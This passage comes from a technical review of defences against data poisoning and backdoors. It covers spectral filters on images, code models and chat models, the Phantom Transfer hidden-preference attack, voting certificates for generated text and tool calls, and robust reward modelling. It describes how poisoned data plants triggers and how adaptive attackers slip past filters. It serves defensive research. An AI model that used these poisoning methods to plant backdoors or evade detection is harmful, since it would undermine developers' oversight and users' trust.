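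Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, retested both filters on CIFAR-10 with a different network and different attacks. They measured how often the network still classified triggered images correctly, so higher is better. In one setting with 1.5% poison, the figure was 19.9% without a defence, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after Spectral Signatures. In another, it was 49.6%, 45.3% and 78.2%. Spectral Signatures did better in all six settings for which they report both filters, the reverse of what Hayase and colleagues found. They used the published code for SPECTRE and wrote their own version of Spectral Signatures, and it isn't clear what explains the reversal. A developer could not safely choose a filter based on either comparison.

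All of these attackers ignored the defence or had at most a general idea of it. Attackers who prepare for a particular defence do better. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang showed that, on simple classification tasks, an attacker can defeat data sanitisation defences, which remove suspicious examples before training. Sever limited the damage from one of their attacks on a spam filter but did not eliminate it. Khaddaj and colleagues cite similar results for backdoors, in which the attacker knew what type of defence to expect and the poisoned features were no longer separate from the clean ones.

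### When is a trigger just a feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of filter. They generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were at least somewhat realistic. A network trained on the result tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on, so the hat worked as a trigger. But someone might have collected exactly the same photographs honestly, from owners who put hats on their cats. No algorithm given only the dataset can therefore determine whether it was poisoned.

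Some backdoors arise without anyone poisoning the training data. In the ordinary ImageNet data, tennis balls are so closely tied to their label that adding one to another picture can change the model's prediction. Earlier researchers had found the same effect with deer antlers in CIFAR-10.

The small language in the hypothetical web corpus was an example of this, because a filter could not distinguish it from poison. The theorems of robust statistics avoid the problem by assuming something about the clean data, such as Gaussian tails or a known variance. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough about natural images to make such assumptions, and the same doubt applies to web text.

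On their account every defence against backdoors assumes something, whether or not its inventors say so. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean features separate. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples don't help the network on clean data, or that every feature the network needs appears in more examples than the attacker can control. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Their definition of strength starts from the output of a feature:

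g(k) = the model's average output on examples with the feature, when exactly k training examples have it

The output here measures how confidently the model gives the example's label. The feature's strength is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the difference that one more such example makes. A working backdoor has to be strong at some k, because the trigger has no effect when k is zero and determines the model's prediction once all the poison is in. If some natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and in their view a defence has no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

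They proved that, under this assumption and if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example well enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. The problem is NP-hard in general, so in practice they search for approximate solutions. In their eight test settings, retrained networks classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly, close to their accuracy on clean images.

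To estimate the strengths, however, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each setting, which rules out the method in this form for large models. The assumption also failed in one setting with 5% poison. Random halves of the dataset contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this, but the researchers found the problem by looking at examples they already knew were poisoned.

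### Filters on source code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi extended Spectral Signatures from images to programs. Their models read a function and predicted its name, and the trigger was a piece of code that never runs. The choice of features was critical. Neither counts of the words in a function nor the model's vectors for single tokens separated the poisoned functions from the clean ones. The output of the model's encoder, which summarises the whole function, separated them clearly in one type of model but not in another. A single direction was not enough either, but they found almost all the poison when they scored each function along several of the top directions. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) suggests this is because code is more varied than images and the signal of a backdoor may spread over more than one direction.

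A larger test was less encouraging. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, to describe Python functions. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data with three kinds of trigger, and without a defence every attack succeeded every time. They then tried 28 settings of the filter, varying the number of directions, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the features. Each cell shows the attack success rate with the setting from earlier papers, then with the best setting for that attack.

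| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Code drawn from a random template | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Code adapted to each function | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

More poison made things harder for the defender here, the opposite of what happened with images. This is probably because the filter leaves some poison behind. If poison makes up 10% of the data and the filter removes nine tenths of it, about 1% remains, which was enough for these attacks to succeed every time. Papers on such filters usually report the share of poison removed, but at 5% and 10% poison, the rank correlation between that share and the actual reduction in attack success was close to zero. The cleanliness of the remaining data predicted the outcome better.

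Le and colleagues found the best settings by filtering the data with each one, retraining the model, and testing it with the trigger, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Using ten or more directions helped at 1% poison, but fewer worked slightly better at the higher rates, so the developer would also need to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned.

A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poison. After filtering with the usual setting, the attack's success rates for the three triggers were 100%, 100% and 25%. With a setting chosen using knowledge of the attack, they were 100%, 50% and 12.5%. All six figures are multiples of 12.5%, so the test sets may have been very small. The filter removed most of the poison in every case, leaving more than 99.9% of the remaining examples clean, yet in half of the cases the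 backdoor worked as well as before. This fits the finding that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. A filter that leaves a tenth of the outliers in place succeeds if the goal is to estimate a mean, but it can leave a backdoor fully working.

### Phantom Transfer

The best-known recent test on chat models is even less favourable, though it is weaker evidence about statistical filters than it seems. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on up to 52,000 short answers to everyday requests. The answers came from a model with a hidden preference for some target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable preference for it, but models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. For instance,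 they named the target when asked for their favourite president or country, which models trained on clean answers almost never did.

None of the eleven defences tried on the data stopped the attack. One defence was a language model given an exact description of the attack and the target to look for, and it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after three of the defences.

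| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of ten points may well be due to chance. The two filters did no better than deleting answers at random.

But neither filter was likely to work, because the datasets were entirely poisoned and had no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. Theorems in robust statistics assume such a majority, and a covariance estimated only from poisoned data describes the poison. The features also came from a separate, general-purpose text encoder that hadn't trained on the poison, while Spectral Signatures relies on a network that has trained on it and learned to respond to it. The experiment therefore shows that these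 filters fail when a malicious supplier has written the entire dataset, which is a realistic danger in fine-tuning. It didn't test them against a small poisoned minority, using features from the fine-tuned model itself.

The attack is in one respect easier to defend against than the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, because its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so a developer can dilute the poison with clean data. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which half the data were clean, and neither the informed language model nor paraphrasing every answer stopped it. They do not report testing the spectral filters on this version.

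Other researchers have begun looking for defences that don't depend on detecting the poison. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defense via Consensus* that filtering works only if the poison has a detectable signature. They propose training a separate model on each data source and keeping what the models agree on.

### Pretraining is untested in these experiments

These experiments used image classifiers, models of source code and fine-tuned chat models, and none of them filtered a pretraining corpus. Even *GradSentry* (2026), a filter designed for language models, is meant for fine-tuning data.

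Storage and computation are not the main obstacle. A large model has thousands of features per layer, whereas a gradient has billions of entries. Storing 4,096 two-byte features for each document in the hypothetical 260-million-document corpus would take about 2 terabytes. Computing them takes a third as much work as a training pass, because the model only has to be run forwards. The developer would then have to pretrain again on the filtered corpus, so the whole process would take somewhat more than twice the computation of ordinary pretraining.

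The bigger difficulty is that web text has no labels. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images shared a class label, so they could make up 5% or 10% of a group of about 5,000 images. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up about one in a million. Their features would have to lie about 1,000σ from the clean mean to dominate the direction of greatest variance, compared with 4.5σ for 250 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's deer. Whitening lowers the requirement in directions where clean text hardly varies, but only if the covariance estimate is accurate there. A developer could also group the documents by topic or style and filter each group, which helps if the poisoned documents end up together, but they might not.

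### What the theorems cover

The theorem for Spectral Signatures assumes that clean and poisoned features are far enough apart, and shows that the direction of greatest variance will then reveal the poison. It doesn't show that training produces this separation, and a backdoor can work without it. The network lowers its loss by giving the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears, and a small shift in a direction where clean features barely vary can be enough for that. On CIFAR-10, the 125 poisoned trucks planted a working backdoor with a separation too small for Spectral Signatures to detect, though SPECTRE could. The 125 dogs labelled as cats escaped both filters.

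SPECTRE's successes have even less theory behind them. The guarantee for its covariance estimate assumes Gaussian clean features and on the order of k²/ε² examples. At 5% contamination, 5,000 images are too few even for k = 4 directions, and SPECTRE often needed far more. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* offers what it calls the first theoretical justification for this kind of filtering, but only in a simplified setting. The near-zero attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are therefore empirical results for particular networks and triggers.

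Developers also can't check this condition in practice, because testing whether poisoned and clean features are separable requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The eigenvalue lemma lets an analyst verify an average without knowing which points are bad, but no similar result holds for backdoors. A filter that removes the 1.5εn highest-scoring examples will also remove that many whether or not they are poisoned. With 125 poisoned truck images, Spectral Signatures removed nearly 190 images, all of them clean.

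## Can certificates for single predictions do better?

Unlike the theorems behind filters, prediction certificates need no assumptions about the clean data. The developer can compute a certificate from the trained models alone, but usually has to train the models differently.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard method for classifiers:

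1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of S groups, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, fixing the order of the examples and the random seed so that the same shard always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all S models and return the answer with the most votes.

Each example's shard has to depend only on that example's content. If the developer assigned examples to shards by their position in a list, an attacker could insert one near the top and move all the later ones into different shards. With content-based assignment, adding or removing an example changes only one shard, and therefore at most one model.

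Suppose the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. The worst a changed model can do is move its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After k changes the lead is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the answer stands whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

A change here means one addition or one deletion. Levine and Feizi count an edited example as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different shard. Planting 250 comments therefore counts as 250 changes, while buying an expired domain and replacing 250 images counts as up to 500. As with any prediction certificate, the guarantee applies even if the training set is already poisoned, provided the attacker made at most k changes.

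In the spam example, an attacker added 100 notes containing "zorbelline" to a set of 100,000 messages. Suppose the provider splits the messages into 1,001 shards and trains one model on each. The notes end up in at most 100 shards, so the scam letter is certain to go to the spam folder if at least 601 models vote for spam, a lead of 201. The models vote on the letter with "zorbelline" at the bottom, so the certificate covers the triggered input. That input would barely affect a guarantee about average error. But each model is trained on only about 100 messages, so the models may not be good enough for 601 of them to vote for spam.

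### The cost of 250 changes

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents at every model size they tested. Certifying an answer against 250 changes requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 shards. With exactly 501 shards, the vote must be unanimous. Dividing the hypothetical corpus of 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 0.52 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original 13 billion.

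If the models don't all agree, the shards have to be smaller still. When 80% vote for one answer and 20% for another, the lead is 60% of the votes, so a lead of 501 requires 835 shards of 0.31 billion tokens each.

The difficulty is that hundreds of weak language models voting together are still a weak language model. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from model to model, but it cannot supply knowledge or skills that none of them has. Computation is not the obstacle. The 501 small models have 13 billion parameters between them, so running them all takes about as much arithmetic as running the single large model, and training them takes about a five-hundredth as much.

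A larger corpus would let a certificate cover more changes. If a developer trained each model on 10 billion tokens, the 260-billion-token corpus would provide 26 shards, and a certificate could cover at most 12 changes. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens would provide about 500 shards of the same size. The number of changes covered grows in proportion to the corpus, while the number of documents an attack needs seems to stay roughly constant, so more data helps the defender in this respect.

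The certificate is also overly pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a model. If every small model needed 250 poisoned documents, as the larger ones did, an attacker would have to plant 250 in each of 251 shards, or about 63,000 in total. But nobody has proved that one document is too few, and Souly and colleagues did not test models trained on so little text.

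### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The third column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and number of shards | Training images | Changes certified for half the images | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
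|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 60,000 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 60,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 50,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 50,000 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 39,209 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB, 100 | 39,209 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples, and a vote among 3,000 such models is accurate. On photographs, which are harder, using 250 shards instead of 50 raised the largest possible certificate from about 25 changes to about 125, but made the models so inaccurate that the typical certificate shrank. The backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 used at least 125 poisoned images in most cases, far more than nine. Ordinary networks also reached about 93% accuracy on clean images, compared with 70% for the vote.

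Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn its features from all the images, without labels, and use its shard only for labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 shards of 50 labels each gave 89.0% accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels. Shards can evidently be very small if the models start from good shared features that the attacker can't change.

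Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, got stronger guarantees from the same data by letting shards overlap. They split the data into S · d small pieces, trained S · d models, and used each piece to train d of them. Each model still learned from 1/S of the data, but the attacker could no longer target models individually. Suppose a poisoned example reaches four models, three of which vote "cat" and one "dog". An attacker who wants "dog" can gain only from the three "cat" votes, so the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks by six votes instead of eight.

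On CIFAR-10 with S = 50 and d = 32, this raised the share of images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3% without reducing accuracy. The largest gains on MNIST and GTSRB were 3.1 and 4.8 percentage points. But the developer has to train 1,600 models instead of 50, which takes 32 times as much computation.

### How far can any defence go?

The same three researchers proposed a general limit. According to Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than order

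N / n

poisoned examples in a training set of N. More precisely, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can make any learner do no better than random guessing on that question by adding and removing about that many examples on average. The intuition is that n examples drawn from such a dataset would typically include some poison.

They proved the relationship in simple cases. In one, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise the answer to each. If there are m equally common inputs, it takes about m examples to see a given one, and an attacker who poisons about 1/m of the data can override the true answer. Learning an isolated fact is similar for a language model. If 260 of 260 million documents contain the fact, n is about a million and N/n is 260. The attacker has to write about 260 documents, as many as contain the fact.

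If the conjecture is right, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its models learn as efficiently as possible from small shards. Developers could then strengthen the certificates by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this by training on randomly altered copies of each image. Their CIFAR-10 models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the number of changes certified. On traffic signs, the number more than tripled.

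The conjectured limit may be too strict for fine distinctions, where robust statistics can tolerate more poisoning. Suppose two classes are Gaussian with variance 1 on a number line, and the right answer depends on which class's mean is closer, by a margin of 0.01. Determining which is closer takes tens of thousands of clean examples, so under the conjecture, a dataset of 100 million could tolerate only a few thousand poisoned ones. But an attacker needs hundreds of thousands to shift a median by 0.01. The proof for Gaussian classes shows only that n is at least a few hundred here, which is consistent with the larger number.

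The conjecture also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it can therefore overestimate the power of an attacker who wants to make many predictions wrong at once, since different predictions may require different poison.

### Why generated text needs a different certificate

A language model makes a series of predictions, each of which depends on the ones before. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that the older certificate fails here because a vote on the tenth token shows how secure that token is only if the first nine stay the same. If poison could change the third token, the models would be continuing a different text, and the certificate for the tenth would no longer apply.

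To certify an exact text, all the models can vote on one token at a time, with each winner added to the text before the next vote. If every vote has a lead of at least 2k + 1, then k changes cannot alter the first token, so the models base the second vote on the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The certificate for the whole passage is the smallest one among its tokens. Ghitu and Wicker call this property *stability*.

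Stability is often more than a user needs. Switching an answer's opening from "You should" to "To do this" violates stability even if the meaning stays the same. The models' votes are also likely to split on such choices, which makes the certificates small. Security usually depends on the model not producing certain outputs, such as instructions to mix two dangerous chemicals. Ghitu and Wicker call an output *valid* at k changes if no attacker limited to k changes could make the vote produce a specified harmful token or phrase.

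### Targeted Partition Aggregation

The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm finds the smallest attack that would make a chosen token win. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token. Token A gets 9 votes, B gets 7, C gets 4, and a harmful token T gets none.

1. The attacker first takes votes from the leader. Two models switch from A to T, and the votes are now 7, 7, 4 and 2.
2. A and B are now level, so the attacker has to reduce both. Two more models switch from each, and the votes are 5, 5, 4 and 6.

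T can win after six changes but not after five. With five changes, T would have five votes while A and B still shared at least eleven, so one of them would have at least six. The output is therefore valid against five changes. Its stability certificate doesn't cover even one change, because switching a single vote from A to B produces a tie.

To check a harmful phrase, the developer gives the models the prompt followed by the phrase's first few tokens, and calculates how many changes it would take to force the next token. The phrase's certificate is again the smallest among its tokens' certificates. This is cautious, because an attacker has to win the vote on every token of the phrase.

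Voting on every token is slow, so Ghitu and Wicker also let each model write several tokens independently before counting votes for whole phrases. Long phrases split the vote because models word the same thing differently. With five-token phrases, the validity certificates were similar to those from token-by-token voting and took about a fifth of the computation.

### Certified tool calls

The largest test concerned agents that choose the right software tool for a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with a billion parameters. They counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful.

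For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to force a different call. This is 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and close to the maximum that 500 models can certify. If an edit counts as a deletion plus an insertion, that means at least 125 edited examples. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The comparison leaves out a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much sharding reduced accuracy. A certified call can also be wrong, and a third of the calls were wrong without any poisoning.

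The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could make all of them vote for the attacker's chosen output.

Training all the models is practical because it takes under two hours on one GPU. Running them is less practical. One model took 0.3 seconds to respond, while 500 models taking turns on one GPU took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds but would need hundreds of times the hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the work of the first 13 and made responses almost six times as fast, but the median certificate fell to 163 changes and the accuracy to 54%.

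### Certificates for preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also certified three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters after DPO. They used 20 shards of a public dataset that pairs harmless answers with helpful but potentially unsafe ones, and treated the unsafe answers as the attacker's goal. With 20 models, a certificate can cover at most nine changes.

Stability was modest even for the best method, which adds a run-off where the models choose between the two leading tokens. On average, it certified about the first eight tokens of a response against one change and about one token against nine changes.

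The validity results depend on what the certificate covers. The table gives the share of prompts for which an attacker provably couldn't force the first harmful token.

| Model | Single prompts, 7 changes | Single prompts, 9 changes | Batch of prompts, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 82.6% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 65.6% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 72.6% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The figures above 90% come from a collective certificate, which bounds how many prompts in a batch of 100 one poisoned dataset could affect. An attacker might need to reach different shards for different prompts, so a budget large enough to affect any single prompt may be too small to affect all of them at once. The certificate is a reasonable measure of damage across a long conversation or many users, but it doesn't protect a particular prompt that the attacker cares about.

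The collective figures are also hard to reconcile with the single-prompt figures. For Gemma, seven well-placed changes could capture about a third of prompts when each prompt is attacked separately. The certificate assumes that a captured model can answer every prompt as the attacker likes, and for most of those prompts, capturing almost any nine of the 20 models would be enough. One poisoned dataset should therefore affect far more than 4.5% of the batch. The published formula also treats models that do not yet vote for the harmful token as impossible to capture, which is the opposite of what the accompanying proof describes. Until someone checks this, it is safer to rely on the single-prompt figures.

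Ghitu and Wicker then tried an actual backdoor attack. They poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the model would bring up a particular topic, such as Tesla or immigration, when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" In the three worst cases, the attack succeeded 40% to 49% of the time on a single model. Its success rate on the ensemble never exceeded 6%.

The certificates cannot explain this result, because poisoning 10% of the data would contaminate all 20 shards. But each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, for 250 steps instead of the single model's 5,000, so it may have learned the backdoor less well. A majority vote also tends to suppress anything each model does less than half the time, though it could strengthen a backdoor that worked more than half the time in most of the models.

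Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning certifies substantially better than DPO, but they did not compare the two on the same task. The supervised fine-tuning experiments used 500 shards and tested tool calling, where the model chooses among known tools, while the DPO experiments used 20 shards and tested open-ended conversation. The training method, the number of shards or the task could explain the gap.

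They also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting rule holds for every prompt, with or without a trigger. But an attacker who writes part of the prompt can look for wording on which even clean models disagree, and the vote then gives a weak certificate or none. So the share of ordinary prompts that a developer can certify doesn't predict the share of triggered prompts that they can certify.

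### Bounding the whole training run

Voting requires many models. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead certify one model by following everything that poison could do to it during training. For each parameter they keep a lowest and a highest possible value, θ_L and θ_U, which start out equal. At every training step, they compute bounds g_L and g_U on the average loss gradient, allowing for any poison in the current batch and for any parameters within the present limits. With step size η, the limits then become

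θ_L ← θ_L − η · g_U

θ_U ← θ_U − η · g_L

After training, a prediction is certified if its lowest possible score is above every other answer's highest possible score. If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the developer also has to cap the size of each example's gradient, because otherwise the attacker's possible effect would have no finite limit. The calculation usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

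However, the limits drift apart. Take a model with one parameter and the loss θ²/2, whose gradient is θ. Suppose earlier poisoning could have put θ anywhere between −1 and 1, and no more follows. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training shrinks any such value by 10% per step. But the upper limit combines the highest value of θ with the gradient at the lowest, which is −1, so after one step it grows to 1 − 0.1 · (−1) = 1.1. After 50 steps it is about 117, although the true value of θ is almost zero.

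In large networks, the method also assumes that the attacker can achieve the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real poison can do. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and useful bounds often require large batches and unusually short training. The method also assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker can poison in each batch, not in the whole dataset.

The experiments used networks with one or a few small layers, or fine-tuned only the last layers of modest image models. One experiment fine-tuned a model to recognise a rare eye condition, using batches of 6,000 scans. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition voting did at least as well as this method in every setting tested, although it used 3,000 models.

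Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) present a later version in *Abstract Gradient Training* that tightens the bounds with mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. They suggest combining trajectory bounds with voting. The voting certificate has to assume that a few poisoned examples are enough to control a model, and a bound for each model could show that they are not.

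Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removed the looseness by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the most damaging attack possible. The exact answer holds only for one random seed and one order of the data. They tested models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 examples. With 100 data points and an hour of computing time, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. Approximate trajectory bounds gave no guarantees on these small datasets.

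| Type of certificate | Largest models in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Partition voting on text | 500 fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters, or 20 with 4 billion |
| Bounds on the training run | Small networks, or the last layers of small image models |
| Exact optimisation | One linear layer, at most 320 training examples |

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a randomised training procedure can reveal about any one person's data. It does so by limiting how much one example can affect the result, which also limits poisoning. Let c be the privacy parameter, which most papers call ε. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure, a procedure is private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^c. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee extends to several poisoned examples. Each change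 contributes another factor of e^c, so for k of them

P(bad outcome after poisoning) ≤ e^(kc) · P(bad outcome with clean data)

The outcome can be anything, including a harmful response to a trigger. But the bound weakens exponentially with k. Suppose c = 1 and a bad outcome has a probability of 0.1% with clean data. One poisoned example can raise this to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. To keep the increase below tenfold for 250 poisoned examples, c would have to be at most 0.009. The bound also applies to the probability across random training runs, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular finished model has the bad outcome.

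The usual way to train privately is to cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to the sum. A smaller c requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. In the experiments of *Witches' Brew* (2020), the noise needed to reduce a poisoning attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

In practice, private training may protect better than the formula suggests. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) reports that attacks did less damage than the theory allows, though they still succeeded with enough poisoned examples. But *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early test in which private training gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did not do well against backdoors.

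## Are the guarantees more useful in fine-tuning and preference training?

Fine-tuning and preference training fit the theorems' assumptions better than pretraining does. The datasets are small enough for a developer to compute a gradient for every example, and the developer may train only a small part of the model. The developer also usually knows who supplied the data. Suppose 200 annotators each label 0.5% of a preference dataset, and the developer assumes that at most two of them are malicious. Then ε is at most 1%, and this limit comes from staff records rather than from the data. Nobody can set such a limit for a web crawl. The reasoning fails if one malicious supplier wrote the whole dataset, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

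### A reward model on frozen features

The easiest case for robust estimation is a linear model on frozen features. The developer runs each text through a trained language model once, stores the numbers that one layer produces, and trains only a weight for each number. The linear model can classify texts or serve as the reward model in RLHF.

Let φ(x, y) be the features of response y to prompt x. A linear reward model with weights θ gives the response a reward r = θ · φ(x, y). Annotators don't supply rewards, only choices between two responses. The usual way to connect the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

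P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₀ − r₁))

A response whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time. To fit θ, the developer subtracts the loser's features from the winner's to get a difference v for each comparison, then minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−θ·v)). This is logistic regression, so the loss is convex. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) showed that DPO reduces to the same calculation if the scores the language model converts to probabilities are linear in frozen features.

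With 4,096 features and 1% contamination, a requirement of order d/ε comes to about 410,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) used 160,000 training comparisons from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset. That is too few by a factor of 2.6, whereas the hypothetical pretraining corpus was too small by a factor of 5,000. But the paper used only 384 features, for which 38,400 comparisons would be enough. Smaller datasets, such as the 2,000 examples that Hillel and colleagues poisoned, still fall short.

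Other conditions are easier to meet too. The gradient for one comparison is −(1 − p)v, where p is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. If the developer scales all features to length 1 or less, neither v nor the gradient can be longer than 2, whatever the attacker writes. Poison in 1% of the comparisons can therefore shift the average gradient by at most 0.04, even without a filter. A single upper limit on the variance of the gradients holds at every θ, which is not true of a neural network. The 160,000 differences, with 4,096 features each, take up 1.3 gigabytes, and refitting the model after each round of filtering is quick.

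The strength of a robust method's guarantee depends on how evenly the differences spread over the feature directions. If they spread perfectly evenly, their standard deviation σ in any direction is at most √(4/4,096), or about 0.03. The excess-risk bound of Gao, Lowy and colleagues is proportional to σ. For 160,000 comparisons, 1% contamination and weights of length at most 10, it is about 0.16, leaving out constants and logarithms. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so this bound would rule out severe general damage. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, σ can be close to 2, and the bound is then about 10, which is too large to rule out even severe damage.

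### From a reward model to a policy

A reward model can be accurate on most comparisons and still misdirect the next stage of training, which favors responses with a high reward. Theorems about preference learning therefore bound the gap in expected reward between the final policy (the rule by which the trained model chooses its responses) and the best policy.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proved the first bounds of this kind for corrupted comparisons. The attacker inspects the dataset and can change both the responses and the choices in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons.

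1. Split the comparisons at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the covariance of the differences v robustly. Rescale the second part with this estimate and filter it.
3. Fit the reward weights to the second part. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the current weights explain best, refit, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
4. Use the third part to train a policy on the learned reward, with a method that is itself robust.

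The theorem needs an assumption called uniform coverage. If all features have length at most 1, then for every direction u of length 1, the average of (u · v)² over clean comparisons must be at least ξ. In other words, the responses that annotators compared must differ noticeably in every direction. For a single response to each prompt, the expected loss of reward is then of order

f(ε) + √d · (ε/ξ) · e^(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

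where f(ε) is the error from policy training, L is the limit on the length of the features, and δ is the probability that the method fails. Apart from f(ε), the loss shrinks almost in proportion to ε.

The theorem requires on the order of d/ε² comparisons, or 41 million for 4,096 features at 1% contamination. It also requires ξ to be at least 5ε, which is a more serious obstacle. Two feature vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the average squared differences add up to at most 4 over all d directions, and ξ can't exceed 4/d. At 1% contamination, the theorem therefore covers at most 80 features. With 4,096 features, it covers at most 0.02% contamination, or about 30 of the 160,000 comparisons, and then requires about 100 billion comparisons. Longer feature vectors would make the condition on ξ easier to meet, but at 1% contamination L would have to be about 51, which multiplies the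 bound by more than 10⁴⁴.

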